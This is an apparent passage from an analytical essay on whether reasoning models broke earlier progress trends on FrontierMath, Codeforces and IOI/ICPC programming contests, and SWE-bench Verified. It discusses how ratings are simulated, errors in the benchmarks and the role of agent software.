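After the first row, every model in the table is a reasoning model, so the later scores can't show how fast ordinary models would have improved. Even the pace among reasoning models depends on whether we count OpenAI's disputed 25% from December 2024. The best score on Tiers 1 to 3 at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, a rise of 0.7 log-odds units in a year if measured from OpenAI's result, but a rate of about 1.7 units a year if measured from o4-mini's score in April. Some of the rise also came from a rule change in November 2025, when Epoch AI let models use ten times as many tokens per problem because models were increasingly running out. In an earlier trial, the larger token limit had raised GPT-5's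 score from 25% to 29%.

Errors in the problems also make the record harder to interpret. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models. In the review that followed, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians checked them. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark. The second version corrected or dropped 147 problems, 19 of them in Tier 4.

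The corrections hardly affect the size of o3's jump. If the highest possible score on the original Tiers 1 to 3 was 57%, the step from 2% to 25% grows from 2.8 to 3.1 log-odds units. The corrections matter much more for Tier 4 in 2026. If models could not score on any of the 19 faulty problems, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would be 61% of the sound problems, and fixing the test would account for almost half of the apparent rise to GPT-5.6 Sol's 83%. This is probably an overestimate, since some errors were minor and models sometimes gave the expected answer to a faulty problem.

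GPT-6 Astra has the best score on Tier 4, 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%. Astra also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, so every problem has now been solved at least once, and Epoch AI considers the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. It took 14 months for all the Tier 4 problems to be solved, although Epoch AI had once warned on its website that some might resist AI for decades.

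Scores start near zero again on a newer test, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*. It counts a problem as solved only if a model proves or disproves an open conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and models could spend $300 on each. The next big jump on this test will be as hard to convert into years of progress at the earlier trend as o3's jump on FrontierMath was.

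### A forecast that came true

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 while it was open. The survey drew 421 people, mostly through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI. One question was about the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. The survey listed the current best score as 2%, then as 24% after the o3 announcement. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

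The overall median was close to the result because it combined two groups whose forecasts missed in opposite directions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before the o3 announcement and 275 who answered after it. The median forecast before the announcement was roughly 10%, about 30 points too low, while the median afterwards was roughly 50%, about 10 points too high.

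Progress during 2025 didn't surprise the later forecasters, who already knew about o3. If anything, it was a little slower than they expected. Their forecasts are no evidence that anyone could have predicted o3's jump itself. The earlier forecasts are more useful for that. They put the rise at 2% to about 10% over 13 months, and at that pace a rise to 25% would take nearly two years. o3 was therefore well ahead of what the earlier forecasters expected. They were hardly sceptics, since half of the survey's respondents thought AI would outperform people at every task by 2030, but they had only one set of scores from a month-old test to go on.

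The result is also hard to interpret. The 24% came from OpenAI's test and the 40.7% from Epoch AI's, which often gives lower scores. Nobody knew at the time how many of the problems were faulty, and 40.7% is about 71% of the 57% ceiling. The researcher who wrote up the results for Epoch AI had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast and concluded that he had been wrong. With a correct answer key, he might have been nearly right, and the median forecast of 40% might have been far too low.

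### Can other tests supply the missing trend?

Older models have scores on MATH, so it is tempting to use them to work out what the same models would have scored on FrontierMath. The logistic equation behind Epoch AI's combined index suggests a way to do it. If both tests depend on the same ability, log-odds on one are a straight-line function of log-odds on the other:

FrontierMath log-odds = *k* × MATH log-odds + constant

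Here *k* is the steepness of FrontierMath's curve divided by the steepness of MATH's, and it can be estimated from two models with scores on both tests. GPT-4o scored 76.6% on MATH and 1% on FrontierMath. o3 scored 97.8% on MATH and either 10% or 18.7% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's tests. The lower o3 score gives a *k* of 0.9, and the higher gives 1.2. Multiplying *k* by the earlier rate on MATH, 1.1 or 1.2 units a year, implies that FrontierMath scores should have been rising by 1.0 to 1.4 units a year. At that rate, going from 2% to 25% would take two to three years.

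This calculation is circular, because o3's score determines both the gain and the rate that the gain is divided by. A higher score would raise both in the same proportion. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 therefore equals the 2.2 or 2.3 years of earlier progress calculated from MATH alone, whatever o3 scored on FrontierMath.

Avoiding circular reasoning would require estimating *k* from models that came before o3. GPT-4o and o1-preview both scored 1% on FrontierMath, although o1-preview was 0.6 units better on MATH. Taken literally, the equal scores imply that *k* is zero and that FrontierMath scores would never have risen. If *k* were 1.2, o1-preview should have scored about 2%, but that is only two more problems out of 180, too small a difference for the launch results to distinguish the two cases.

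A larger set of benchmarks would reduce the noise, and Epoch AI reports that its combined index predicts scores on individual tests well. Epoch AI also publishes a mathematics version, and Lee reports a record score of 170 for Astra on it in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Some evidence suggests that one ability explains much of the performance on FrontierMath too. Of the 165 problems that models had solved by October 2025, 140 were solved in at least two of Epoch AI's six groups of test runs, so different models tended to solve the same problems. But ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 that no other system had, so some problems evidently depend on obscure knowledge as well as reasoning.

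Any backward estimate also assumes that reasoning training left the relationship between the tests unchanged. If the training helped more with long, unfamiliar problems than with school competition problems, a *k* estimated from reasoning models would be wrong for earlier models. Such a difference is quite plausible, and checking for it would require non-reasoning models that solve enough FrontierMath problems for the relationship to be measured.

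## How fast did competitive programming ratings rise?

Compared with earlier general-purpose language models, o1 was about two years ahead of trend on Codeforces, and o3 was three to five years ahead. Compared with the best AI systems of any kind, o1 was slightly behind trend, because DeepMind had already built specialised programs for these contests, while o3 was still ahead, though possibly by only a year. These figures are rough because the ratings come from simulated contests, and the rules of the simulation can shift a rating by hundreds of points.

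### From a contest rank to a rating

A 400-point lead on Codeforces means odds of ten to one, so the stronger contestant finishes ahead about 91% of the time. A person's rating moves after each contest, depending on whether they placed higher or lower than it predicted. A model that has never competed has no such history. Testers instead run it on past contests, insert its results into the human standings and look for the rating that best explains its rank. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, give the usual calculation, which is essentially

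number of people ahead of the model = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((*R* − *R*ᵢ)/400))

Here *R* is the model's rating, *R*ᵢ is the rating of person *i*, and the sum runs over everyone in the contest. A computer tries different values of *R* until the two sides match. Suppose 1,000 people enter, all rated 1500, and 240 of them finish ahead of the model. Each person's chance of beating the model must then be 24%, which puts the model 200 points above them, at 1700.

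A contestant's rank depends on the number of problems solved and on points lost for slow solutions and for wrong submissions before a correct one. A model can work on every problem at once, so its finishing time depends mostly on how many computers it has. OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* therefore gives o3 the median score of the people who solved the same problem after the same number of failures.

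The number of submissions allowed matters even more. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) rated OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium setting at 1793 with one attempt per problem and 2334 with ten. Most published ratings allow ten attempts, which is legitimate because human contestants may also resubmit.

Even the order of submissions can change a model's rating. *When Elo Lies* compared submitting a correct program first with submitting it after all the failures, and one model's rating in one contest changed by 394 points. The typical effect was much smaller, averaging between 17 and 70 points for DeepSeek V3.1. Repeating the same contests shifted a model's average rating by up to 349 points. Moving to a different division shifted it by up to 1,122, though some of that shift is probably luck because there were only two contests per division. The paper also cites two published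 ratings for the same version of DeepSeek-R1, 2029 and 1530.

### AlphaCode got there first

DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe how it works:

1. A language model trained on code writes up to a million or so programs for each problem.
2. AlphaCode runs them on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminates about 99%.
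3. A second model invents more test inputs, and AlphaCode groups together programs that give the same outputs.
4. AlphaCode submits one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all.

The researchers tested AlphaCode on ten contests from December 2021, using Codeforces' own judge. On average it ranked in the top 54.3% of entrants, which they converted to a rating of 1238. Different assumptions about its speed would have put it anywhere from the top 48.4% to the top 77.2%. Without the ten-submission limit it reached the top 48.8%, but needed an average of 28.8 submissions per solved problem, up from 2.4.

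AlphaCode 2 followed in December 2023. It used Google's Gemini Pro model to write programs and a second version of Gemini Pro to choose among them. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), it solved 43% of 77 recent problems, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. It needed only about a hundred programs to perform as well as AlphaCode did with a million.

The report places AlphaCode 2 at the 85th percentile of entrants, "just between" the Codeforces ranks Expert and Candidate Master, but doesn't give it a numerical rating. The boundary between those ranks is 1900. But OpenAI puts a rating of 1673 at the 89th percentile, which would make the 85th percentile about 1600. The two companies may be comparing their systems with different groups of people, so any estimate from 1600 to 1900 is reasonable.

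| Date | System | Kind | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | AlphaCode | Specialised | 1238 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | General-purpose | 392 |
| December 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | Specialised | about 1600–1900 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | General-purpose | 808 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Reasoning | 1258 |
| September 2024 (announced) | o1 | Reasoning | 1673 |
| December 2024 (announced) | o3, early checkpoint | Reasoning | 2724 |
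| April 2025 | o4-mini, with tools | Reasoning | 2719 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Reasoning | 3455 |

GPT-4o was rated 430 points below AlphaCode, a system more than two years older, and would have beaten it in about one contest in 13. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, only matched AlphaCode. This was a large advance for a general-purpose model, but AlphaCode had reached that level in 2022.

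GPT-4's rating is the least reliable in the table. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model solved nothing in about half of the simulated contests, and each of those counted as a rating of zero. Its average rating is therefore far below its ratings in the contests where it solved at least one problem.

### Two earlier trends

From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, ratings rose by about 360 points a year. From AlphaCode to AlphaCode 2, they rose by about 200 points a year if AlphaCode 2's rating was 1600, or about 360 if it was 1900. The next table shows how many years ahead of each trend the reasoning models were when OpenAI announced them. Negative numbers mean a model was behind the trend.

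| Earlier trend | o1-preview | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models only | 0.9 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| All systems, AlphaCode 2 at 1600 | −2.5 | −0.4 | 4.7 |
| All systems, AlphaCode 2 at 1900 | −2.6 | −1.4 | 1.2 |

With all systems included, the baseline is the same whether it ends in late 2023 or September 2024, because no system released in between beat AlphaCode 2. For general-purpose models, a baseline ending in 2023 would include only GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, whose rating has the same problem with zeros. Those two models aren't enough for a separate estimate.

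Each trend is based on only two systems, so small corrections to their ratings can change it a lot. If GPT-4's rating should have been 600, general-purpose models were improving by only about 180 points a year. o1 would then have been 4.5 years ahead of trend and o3 more than ten, which would make o3 one of the few AI results to pass AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity. But the ten-year figure depends too heavily on a guess about GPT-4's rating to be reliable.

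Comparing o1 with GPT-4o shows what reasoning training did for language models. AlphaCode 2 is the better baseline for how well any AI could do in a programming contest in 2024, and o1 was unremarkable by that standard. However, AlphaCode 2 was impractical for ordinary use, since it needed a million programs per problem and Google DeepMind called it too costly to run at scale.

### How o3 reached 2724

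OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for o3 in December 2024. The next day, Codeforces user raoxj (2024) pointed out in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that there was very little public information about how OpenAI calculated such numbers. OpenAI explained its method two months later in a paper that gave a slightly different rating of 2724.

The paper lists results for 102 problems from twelve contests. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 solutions, and a learned scoring function selected up to ten to submit. o3 solved 73 of the problems this way. Its success rates on individual attempts imply that it would have solved about 62 with ten randomly chosen solutions per problem, and about 46 with one. On one problem, the scoring function ranked a correct solution first even though only 6 of the 1,162 were correct.

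This selection makes o3 harder to compare with o1. OpenAI reported the effect of selection separately for o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training in programming. It was rated 1807 without selection, 2092 after discarding programs that failed the public tests, and 2214 with a full selection strategy. If selection also added about 400 points to o3's rating, o3 would have been rated about 2320 without it, and its lead over the general-purpose trend would fall from 4.8 years to 3.6. The comparison with AlphaCode doesn't need this correction, because AlphaCode also chose its submissions from a huge number of programs.

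### The 2024 programming olympiad

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school students. Contestants get six problems over two days. Each problem's 100 points are divided among subtasks, so a program that works only for small inputs still earns some of them. The organisers let o1-ioi take part under the same conditions as the students, with ten hours in total and up to 50 submissions per problem.

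Human engineers largely designed the selection strategy. They split each problem into subtasks and had the model write 10,000 solutions for each subtask. The model also wrote random test inputs, which the system used to group solutions that behaved alike. The system ranked the groups using a scoring formula with weights tuned on earlier olympiads, then submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest subtask.

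o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, close to the median contestant. Submitting 50 random solutions would have earned 156 on average, so the engineering was worth nearly 60 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection at all, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal line of about 360. The model could therefore write gold-medal solutions, but neither it nor its engineers could reliably tell which ones they were.

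o3 closed most of that gap. OpenAI later ran it on the same six problems, giving it each problem whole and sampling about 1,000 solutions. The engineers' only rule was to submit the 50 solutions on which o3 had spent the most computing. It scored 396 points, enough for gold under the contest's limits. o3 had also begun checking its own work. On some problems it wrote a slow but simple program, ran it on small inputs and compared the results with those of its faster one. Nobody had programmed it to do this.

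OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, using a newer version than the one rated on Codeforces. OpenAI reports that the model's training data ended before the olympiad and that a search of the data found no sign of the problems. The comparison with o1-ioi is good evidence that further reinforcement learning can replace hand-built selection, but it can't be converted into years of earlier progress, since no earlier language model has a comparable IOI score.

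### Do the ratings survive outside checks?

Companies calculated most of these ratings for their own models. CodeElo, a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, removes one source of error by submitting each program to Codeforces' own judge. It rated o1-mini at 1578, reasonably close to OpenAI's figure of 1650. *LiveCodeBench Pro* criticizes CodeElo for relying on archived problems, which newer models may have seen in training.

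LiveCodeBench Pro collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the IOI and university contests, capturing each one as the contest began, before any solutions were online. Each model got one attempt per problem, with no tools. The ratings ignore speed, because assuming that a model types instantly can add 200 to 300 points.

| Model | Kind | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |
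| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 12.7% | 0% | 0% | 557 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Ordinary | 28.2% | 5.6% | 0% | 1006 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o4-mini, high setting | Reasoning | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |

The rating of 2116 for o4-mini is about 600 points below OpenAI's. Extra attempts explain much of the difference, and the researchers suspect that tools explain most of the rest, because a model with a terminal can run its program on the sample inputs before submitting. But GPT-4o's rating is also lower than in OpenAI's test, so the gap between the two models is still 1,524 points, about 80% of the 1,911-point gap in OpenAI's ratings. At the general-purpose rate, that puts o4-mini a little over three years ahead of trend in April 2025, instead of more than four.

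DeepSeek's models again give the cleanest comparison, with R1 rated 885 points above V3. Turning on extended thinking in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet added only 188 points. Reasoning training can produce a very large gain, but the size depends a lot on how the company does the training.

No model solved any of the hard problems, those rated above 3000. The researchers concluded that models were strong at writing correct code and applying known techniques, but much weaker when a solution depends on one unexpected observation. When they compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating, they found that the model made 34 more errors in the basic idea of the algorithm and 25 fewer in the logic of the code.

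OpenAI's results suggest that models could solve some of the hard problems. Its Codeforces set included 22 problems rated above 3000, and o3 solved three of them. It needed selection from 1,162 attempts, and only 3% to 12% of its attempts on those three problems were correct. With one attempt per problem, o3 would usually have solved almost none of the 22.

The ratings of the leading models fell in the most recent contests. o4-mini dropped from above 2300 to around 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost 600 points. The researchers suggest that problem-setters had begun writing problems that are hard for AI, to discourage cheating. If so, models' ratings will understate their progress on the kind of problem earlier models faced.

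By 2026, models that anyone can download were scoring much higher on the same benchmark. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports single-attempt scores of 78.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 83.8% for GLM-5.2. These scores combine all difficulty levels, so they don't show how many hard problems the models solved. Recent contests give better evidence of that.

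### From gold medals to first place

OpenAI's system finished at the 98th percentile at the 2025 IOI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. This is well within the gold medal range, which covers the top twelfth of contestants. A year earlier, o1-ioi placed at the 49th percentile.

The next test was the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in September 2025. Teams of three university students had five hours and one computer to solve twelve problems, with no credit for partial solutions. OpenAI's system solved all 12, one more than the best human team. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison, GPT-5 answered 11 correctly and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. The experimental model also chose which solutions to submit, and OpenAI had trained neither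 model specifically for the contest.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, which would have placed it second, according to Lin and Cheng (2025) in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. The ten included Problem C, which no university team solved, according to Breuer (2025) in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. TechSpot reports that neither company officially entered. ByteDance later tested its Seed 2.0 Pro model on the problems from the World Finals and four Chinese regional contests held that autumn. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model solved 73% of them within eight attempts and did well enough for gold in all five contests.

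AI systems again outscored every human contestant in 2026, including an OpenAI entry in a contest run by AtCoder, a Japanese competitive programming site. In August, a system from the chip company NVIDIA scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI problems. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports that the winning student, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. NVIDIA ran its system during the contest, before the problems were public, under the students' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but the organisers did not supervise the run.

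| IOI | System | Submissions per problem | Points | Gold line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-ioi | 50 | 213 | about 360 |
| 2024 | o1-ioi | 10,000 | 362 | about 360 |
| 2024 | o3 (after the contest) | 50 | 396 | about 360 |
| 2025 | NVIDIA's general version (after the contest) | 50 | 502 | 438 |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's competition version | 50 | 535 | 361 |

NVIDIA's method brought back much of the engineering that o3 had seemed to make unnecessary. The system submits ten varied solutions in each of five rounds, writing each new set based on which subtasks the last ten solved. On the 2025 problems, a single solution per problem from the general version averaged 304 points. The five rounds raised that to 502.

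Ficek and colleagues also found that a model could learn most of this skill by imitation. They trained a small model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its single-attempt score on the 2025 IOI rose from 130 to 280 points. Reinforcement learning then added only 11 more. Once one company has a strong reasoning model, others can apparently catch up without repeating all the original training.

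Codeforces ratings have also kept rising. Google reported a rating of 3455 without tools for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, according to Codeforces user dhuamanilu. The best rating rose by about 640 points a year between o3's announcement and that date, compared with 200 to 360 before reasoning models. Gemini's rating was 5.7 years ahead of the trend for general-purpose systems and two to seven years ahead of the trend for all systems. Its lead was larger than o3's in every case, which suggests a lasting change in the rate of progress as well as a one-time jump.

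The evidence that the slope changed is weaker than the evidence for the jump. It depends on comparing two companies' simulations, and a difference of a few hundred points between their methods could account for much of the apparent acceleration. Ratings also become less precise as a model nears the top of the standings, because they depend on the few people who still finish ahead of it. If nobody does, the formula has no solution, since only an infinite rating would give every opponent a zero chance of winning. This problem appears sooner in easier contests. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, warns that the best models now do so well in Division 2 contests that their ratings may be statistical outliers.

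## Did SWE-bench scores break their trend or continue it?

SWE-bench scores mostly continued their trend. They were rising steeply before reasoning models existed, and both o1 and the public version of o3 scored about what a line through earlier models' scores predicts. That line is based on very few models, though, and much of the early rise came from better agent software, which lets a model search, edit and run code.

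### From 2% to 97%

SWE-bench began with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave each model a problem report and some files found by a keyword search. The model had to write its patch in one go, without exploring the project or running any code. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Ten months later, the best system on the public leaderboard solved 20%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI had asked 93 developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each. It removed every task that any reviewer considered seriously unfair, 68% of those reviewed, and chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. With the same software, GPT-4o solved 16% of the full set and 33.2% of the new one, so a single trend line can't combine scores from the two sets.

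The table's July 2026 scores come from Vals AI, and most of the others come from the companies that made the models. OpenAI's "five tries" were chances to produce a patch, not to pass the tests. The other named models had one attempt per task.

| Date | Model | Agent software | Task set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Keyword search only | Full | 2.0% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Keyword search only | Full | 3.8% |
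| Spring 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-agent | Full | 12.5% |
| August 2024 | Best leaderboard system | Any | Full | 20% |
| March 2024 (tested later) | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic's | Verified | 22.2% |
| May 2024 (tested later) | GPT-4o | Agentless | Verified | 33.2% |
| June 2024 (tested later) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's | Verified | 33.4% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Agentless, five tries | Verified | 41.3% |
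| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Anthropic's | Verified | 49.0% |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI's, five tries | Verified | 48.9% |
| December 2024 (announced) | o3, early checkpoint | OpenAI's, five tries | Verified | 71.7% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's | Verified | 62.3% |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI's | 477 tasks | 69.1% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's | Verified | 72.5% |
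| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic's | Verified | 74.5% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI's | 477 tasks | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's | Verified | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's | Verified | 93.9% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 95.0% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 96.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 97.0% |

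The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, beat o1-preview on SWE-bench by almost 8 points and matched the full o1 six weeks before o1 came out. It was far behind o1 in competition mathematics, where Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* gives it 16% on AIME 2024, compared with 74% for o1.

### Better software or better models?

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, kept the model the same and changed the software it used. The new software gives the model simple commands for searching a project, viewing a file 100 lines at a time and replacing a range of lines. It rejects edits that would break the code's syntax and shows the model the error. With this software, GPT-4 Turbo's score on the full set rose from 1.3% to 12.5%, a gain of 2.4 log-odds units. Upgrading from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus, with keyword search both times, added only 0.7 units.

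Most of the gain came from letting the model run commands. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% with keyword search, 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with SWE-agent. Removing SWE-agent's special editor lowered its score from 18% to 10.3%. OpenAI found that another team's software had raised GPT-4's score on Lite to 28.3%.

The best score on the full SWE-bench set rose by 3.1 log-odds units a year from October 2023 to August 2024. Much of that rise came from programmers learning how to connect a language model to a large body of code. They could make the first big improvements only once, so we should not expect the same rate to last.

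The software built around a model seems to matter less for stronger models. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Ganhotra, 2024) points out that in December 2024 it could move Claude 3.5 Sonnet from ninth place on the Verified leaderboard to third. A few months later, Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* reported 65.4% from adding o1 to a system built around Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only 3 points more than Anthropic got from the Claude model alone. In July 2025, SWE-bench's developers reached 65% with mini-SWE-agent, an agent written in 100 lines of Python.

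By 2026, models sometimes scored lower with elaborate software than with simpler software. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding program. The difference is 0.4 log-odds units, a sixth of what SWE-agent had added to GPT-4 Turbo. Epoch AI considers the software as important as the model's raw ability. That was clearly true in early 2024, but these later comparisons suggest the software mattered less as models learned to use a plain command line.

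### The trend before and after o1

SWE-bench is too new for a baseline that ends in 2023. For the longer baseline, the fairest data come from Anthropic's October 2024 tests of older models. Anthropic ran every model with the same minimal agent, which consisted of a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.

From Claude 3 Opus to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released before o1-preview, SWE-bench scores rose at a rate of 1.9 log-odds units a year, which means the odds of solving a task grew almost sevenfold each year. Extending this trend to October 2024 gives a score of 48.9%, and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0%. The next table extends the same trend to the reasoning models.

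| Model | Date | Predicted score | Actual score | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 44% | 41.3% | −0.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 55% | 48.9% | −1.5 |
| o3, early checkpoint | December 2024 (announced) | 57% | 71.7% | 4.2 |
| o3, as released | April 2025 | 71% | 69.1% | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 81% | 74.9% | −2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | −3.7 |
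| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 94% | 93.9% | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 96% | 97.0% | 1.1 |

No reasoning model publicly available in 2024 or 2025 scored above the trend line. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, close to the trend line's 90%, but Epoch AI reports that the actual score was 80.9%.

The line is based on only two models, so some of this close agreement is luck. With 500 tasks, sampling error alone means the rate could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.9 units a year. Adding the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrows the range to between 1.5 and 2.3. That model came out after o1-preview, but it can be included because the trend is for ordinary models.

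Fitting the reasoning models separately gives nearly the same slope. The table of scores includes 11 reasoning models that set a record when they came out (counting o3 from its public release). A line through all 11 rises by 2.0 units a year, and a line through the seven released by the end of 2025 rises by 1.5. Neither rate is faster than that of the ordinary models.

Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, estimates that the odds of solving a Verified task multiplied by about 5.8 each year from October 2024 to July 2026, a rise of 1.8 log-odds units a year. The estimate combines 14 scores from companies' own tests and independent ones, which can differ noticeably for the same model. GPT-5, for example, scored 74.9% in OpenAI's test and 69.0% in Vals AI's, a gap equal to about two months of progress. Because the data begin a month after o1-preview, they can't show on their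 own whether the rate changed. But the estimated rate is close to the earlier rate of 1.9, which suggests that the trend continued.

If the trend broke, it did so in 2026. Vals AI used mini-SWE-agent for nearly all its tests, which removes most of the effect of changing software. The best score in its tests rose from 69.0% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 78.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, or about one log-odds unit a year. It then reached 97.0% by late July, or about five units a year. This acceleration came more than a year after o1 and o3. Faulty and memorised tasks also make scores in that range especially hard to interpret.

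### The case for a break

The early o3 checkpoint is the best evidence for a jump. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that it scored 22.8 points higher than o1, which had come out 15 days before OpenAI announced o3. That gain equals half a year of earlier progress. OpenAI attributes the gain to much more computing power for training, but it names the software used only for o1-preview (Agentless), so different software may have contributed to o3's score.

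The trend had caught up by o3's public release. McKay, in *Anthropic Drops Claude Opus 4.1*, gives the released model's score as 69.1%, slightly lower than the checkpoint's. One could reasonably call o3 four months early as a measure of what OpenAI could do internally, but it had no lead over the trend when programmers could use it.

A second argument is that the baseline is too steep. Anthropic designed its agent for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the agent may have suited older models less well. If Claude 3 Opus could have scored 27% instead of 22.2% with software designed for it, the two-model rate would fall from 1.9 to 1.0 units a year. The keyword-search results also imply a rate of about 1.0 between the releases of Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Measured against a trend that starts at Claude 3 Opus's 22.2% and rises at that rate, o3 was 15 months early when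 OpenAI announced it and 10 months early when it came out.

This is a serious objection, but the evidence for the slower rate is weak. The keyword-search rate depends on two scores below 4%, from a test that gave models no way to explore the code. Even if Claude 3 Opus is given a score of 27%, a line from that score to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's would rise by 1.5 units a year, the same rate as the reasoning models through 2025.

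The hardest argument to test is that the trend would have flattened without reasoning training. Every record in the table after October 2024 belongs to a reasoning model, so there is no series of ordinary frontier models for comparison. Reasoning training may have kept the trend going by replacing an exhausted method, but a fitted line could look the same if the earlier method had never slowed down.

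Even with these doubts, SWE-bench scores are more likely to have continued their trend than MATH or Codeforces scores. An ordinary model kept pace with o1, and the measured slope didn't increase in the following year. One likely reason is that fixing software depends heavily on finding the right files, using tools and recovering from mistakes. Anthropic found that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and tried several solutions instead of repeating one mistake. OpenAI, by contrast, hadn't trained o1-preview to use coding tools. The released o3 is 0 to 10 months ahead of trend, depending on the baseline, and the lower end is more plausible.

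### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing a correct solution. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem report, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. Other tests check for features that are not in the problem report. One of these tests covers three separate problems, although the model gets a description of only one.

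About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If no model could solve OpenAI's 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and correcting for that limit would raise the o3 checkpoint's lead over the trend from four months to seven. But Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Either many of the flaws left the tasks solvable, or the model had some other way of knowing what the tests required.

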